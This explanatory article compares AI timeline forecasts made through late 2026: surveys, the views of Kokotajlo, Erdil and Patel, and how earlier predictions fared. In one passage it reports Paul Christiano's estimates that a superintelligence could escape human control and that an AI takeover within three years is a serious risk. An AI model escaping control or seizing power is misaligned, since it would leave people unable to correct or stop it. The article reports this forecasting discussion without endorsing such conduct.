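| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Affordable AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations | Median 2050, if it comes before 2100 |
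| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2047, if it comes before 2100 |
| American adults | August 2026 | AI able to make a Nobel-level discovery | 39% expect it by 2030 |
| Anthropic staff | August 2026 | The same | 91% expect it by 2030 |
| Kokotajlo and the AI Futures Project | 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Kokotajlo and the AI Futures Project | 10 November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |
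| Patel | 13 November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Paul Christiano | 16 November 2026 | Superintelligence that people could hardly control | About one third within a year, if nobody slows down |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 27 November 2026 | Intelligence explosion yielding AI better than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | 27 November 2026 | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
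| Ege Erdil | 27 November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| John Quiggin | Late November 2026 | AI transforms most activities, beyond coding and mathematics | No date; thinks it a bit less likely than not |

Much of the spread comes from comparing different events. Erdil gave two figures on the same day that are more than a decade apart. Kurzweil's dates differ by 16 years, and the earlier one is close to Patel's. The AI Futures Project and the panel's experts could both be right if a superhuman AI researcher arrived in 2027 but companies kept it to themselves or it couldn't yet do every office job.

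The panel's medians are also too early to read as overall forecasts, because they apply only if the milestone arrives before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance. Under that condition, experts put a 25% chance on the milestone arriving before 2039 and a 75% chance on it arriving before 2065. If the remaining 20% is counted as "later or never", the overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s.

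Some claims about the singularity have no clear milestone, so events can't easily prove them wrong. In October, Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 477* that it was evident that "we're in the early stages of the singularity". The AI critic Gary Marcus had already complained about such announcements in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, writing that nobody knows what the word means and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had used it without defining it.

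### Kokotajlo and Erdil

Daniel Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, and Ege Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, disagree even when asked about the same milestone. In their November 2026 discussion, Patel asked both how likely superintelligence was within the next few years. Kokotajlo gave it more than a 50% chance. Patel summarized Erdil's estimate as around 20% before 2029, while Erdil himself said perhaps 10 to 20% over the next three years.

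Erdil says he and Kokotajlo differ mainly over a software-only explosion, meaning something like ten years of progress in six months. Erdil doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence that one will happen. Kokotajlo thinks AI companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and that progress would then probably accelerate a lot. He expects current weaknesses, such as the need for enormous amounts of data, to disappear fairly quickly as a result.

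A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this one belief matters. Suppose Kokotajlo and Erdil both gave an 80% chance to full automation of AI research before 2029. If Kokotajlo thought such automation had a 70% chance of leading quickly to superintelligence, he would give a 56% chance to both steps happening. If Erdil thought it had a 25% chance, his figure would be 20%, even though they agreed about how soon AI could do the research.

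The two men agreed that the gap between their probabilities isn't huge and that society needs a workable plan either way. Even a one-in-five chance of superintelligence within a few years is very high for something so consequential.

### Open-ended work and the physical economy

A forecaster could agree with Kokotajlo about AI research and still expect other fields to take decades. Reed's view that AI needs real-world problems to practise on leads to that conclusion. Christiano disagrees because he thinks a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still be too capable for people to compete with or control. So Reed and Christiano would probably give very different dates for AI that surpasses people at open-ended work, even if they agreed on when AI companies would automate their own research.

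Beliefs about the economy matter most for milestones that include physical work or a transformed society. The panel also rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Experts gave a 35% chance to an impact like electricity's and 11% to one like the rise of humans. Patel's date for superintelligence is a decade before 2040, so someone who accepted it would probably choose the higher level, unless they also expected factories and institutions to adapt slowly. Quiggin questions how far AI will spread beyond coding and mathematics, so his view doesn't translate easily into a date for superintelligence.

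Anthropic's survey suggests that people's own experience with AI also affects their forecasts. Anthropic's staff and American adults largely agreed about what AI could already do. But among those who use it at work, 59% of the staff said it cuts the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of American adults. More than half of the staff thought that by 2030 AI could handle at least four fifths of what they do now, while only 5% of American workers expected that for their own jobs.

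A Korean-language summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the sample sizes as 10,980 American adults and 1,334 staff. It also reports that when the researchers put each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model, median growth in 2030 was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for the staff, with beliefs about time savings contributing most to the gap. Even the public's answers therefore imply growth that Moll and Imas would call massive. Most respondents presumably had no such growth rate in mind, so the result may reflect the model more than their expectations.

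Both groups in Sacher and colleagues' study saw much the same link between AI doing more of their own work and higher unemployment, so they don't seem to hold rival theories of the economy. Anthropic's staff may be right because they see new models first, or they may be generalising too much from software, where AI is unusually helpful.

### Why one person's figures can seem to clash

Erdil's 20% chance of an explosion before 2029 is consistent with his median of 2040 for full automation. A median is the date by which the chance reaches 50%. If an explosion before 2029 would lead to full automation by 2040, it accounts for 20 of those 50 percentage points. The other 30 must come from the 80% of cases without an early explosion, so his figures imply about a 37% chance of full automation by 2040 in those cases.

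A most likely year can also differ from a median. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe superhuman AI arriving in 2027. That was their most likely year at the time, but their medians were somewhat later. Suppose a forecaster gives superhuman AI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 5% in 2030, and spreads the remaining 50% thinly over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but there is an 80% chance that it won't arrive that year, and the median is the end of 2030.

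AI forecasts often have a long tail of late dates. The AI Futures Project says one reason is that it expects growth in computing power and research staff to slow. If AI companies don't reach the milestone while these are growing quickly, each later year brings less progress, so the remaining probability is spread over many years.

Christiano gives superintelligence about a one-third chance within a year if nobody slows down, but says the risk of an AI takeover in that year is more like 10% than 1%. The takeover figure can be lower because superintelligence might remain under control or take longer than a year to escape it, and because the 10% allows for companies slowing down.

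*Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports a lecture in which Christiano said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He meant that AI systems would be in control and people would be as powerless to stop them as a private citizen would be to stop the American military. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026) reports that he put the three-year risk near 50% if AI companies don't act to prevent it. His takeover figures cover different periods and depend on different assumptions about what companies do.

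Clark's probabilities are easier to combine because they refer to the same milestone. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*, Clark gave it a 30% chance by 2027. His 60% chance by the end of 2028 therefore leaves 30 percentage points for 2028 alone. If 2027 ended without such an AI, his original figures would imply about a 43% chance for 2028.

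### What changed in autumn 2026

*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland moving their AGI dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported a new date of 2034 for superintelligence. But Kokotajlo pointed out that the group's dates were already later than 2027 when *AI 2027* came out, so the change was smaller than a comparison with the scenario suggested.

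By April, Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). This milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines had shortened only slightly. At that point, Kokotajlo put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving before 2029 at 50%.

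Less than three months later, he and his colleagues all thought it would probably happen in 2027. The biggest reason was METR's report on Anthropic, from which they estimated that AI had sped up overall progress by a factor of about 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

Lifland and colleagues tried several ways of updating the forecast. Extending the recent trend in "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments, put the superhuman researcher in July or September 2027. Extending the productivity gains reported by Anthropic's staff put it in mid-2028. When they kept only the model runs that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, the median date was February 2027, but it moved later when they also required the runs to match a slower pace in May.

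These results agree fairly well, but nearly all of them depend on data from one company, so they don't independently confirm one another. The August model may have failed because it was too pessimistic about automation, the possibility Lifland and colleagues investigate. Or the estimated speed-up may be too high, since METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's overall pace had risen only 1.3-fold. Someone who had trusted the August model should give that second explanation some weight.

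Mowshowitz thinks the move towards earlier dates is broadly right but that some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. He also thinks much of the change in forecasts should have come months earlier, because OpenAI and Anthropic were already describing how much AI helped their research.

Patel changed his mind even more. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030 or even in 2027. He attributes the change to three months of debating the question and watching AI's progress in mathematics.

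Patel also cites evidence that AI is already speeding up research. Besides METR's report, he mentions that the heaviest tenth of AI users among OpenAI's researchers went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day to more than $7,000 over the summer. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. These figures support his shorter timeline for AI research better than his date for every other field, because that date also depends on automated researchers finding a way to learn from much less data.

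### How earlier forecasts fared

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated how fast AI's abilities would improve. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares 18 months of predictions with what happened. His own forecast, which was higher than most, was that AI would score 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

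The largest error was also in mathematics. In December 2024, the median prediction of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, about 28 years before the predicted date. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%.

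The forecasting panel made a similar mistake in the spring of 2026. Its median expert predicted that, by the end of the year, AI would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take people 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had measured one model at 3.1 hours.

Todd blames his errors partly on uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. He often predicted something between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. When scores are low, going from 2% to 4% is about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a small early gain can come before a very large one.

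Forecasters have been more accurate about AI's effect on the wider economy than about AI companies' revenue. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had already reached $100 billion by July. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by this point. Two companies can grow very fast with little effect on an economy as large as America's.

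*AI 2027* overestimated measurable AI progress in 2025 but underestimated later revenue. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, first calculated that progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, then raised this to about 75% when more data came in. The scenario put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

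Earlier predictions have missed their deadlines. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years. Good's ultraintelligent machine did not arrive by the end of the twentieth century. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because AI would be better at the job within five years. AI became good at reading many kinds of scan, but hospitals still needed more radiologists in 2025. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020, but Tesla didn't begin its first small paid service until 2025, with a company monitor in each car.

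These failures don't cancel out the recent underestimates, because benchmark forecasts concern tasks with clear scores, while Hinton's and Musk's predictions also depended on hospitals, roads and regulators. The recent record is therefore a good reason to expect faster progress than forecast in mathematics and programming, but a weaker reason to move every date in the table earlier. Eighteen months is also a short time to test forecasts that extend to 2050.

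Company leaders' predictions were slightly too early, according to Todd. He suggests that events they predicted within six months usually took between six and 18 months. In March 2025 Dario Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. At Anthropic, his own company, Claude's share was just over 80% in May 2026, 14 months later. In October 2025 OpenAI set a goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If that also took up to three times as long as planned, it could arrive as late as early 2033, though Todd based his rule on much shorter forecasts.
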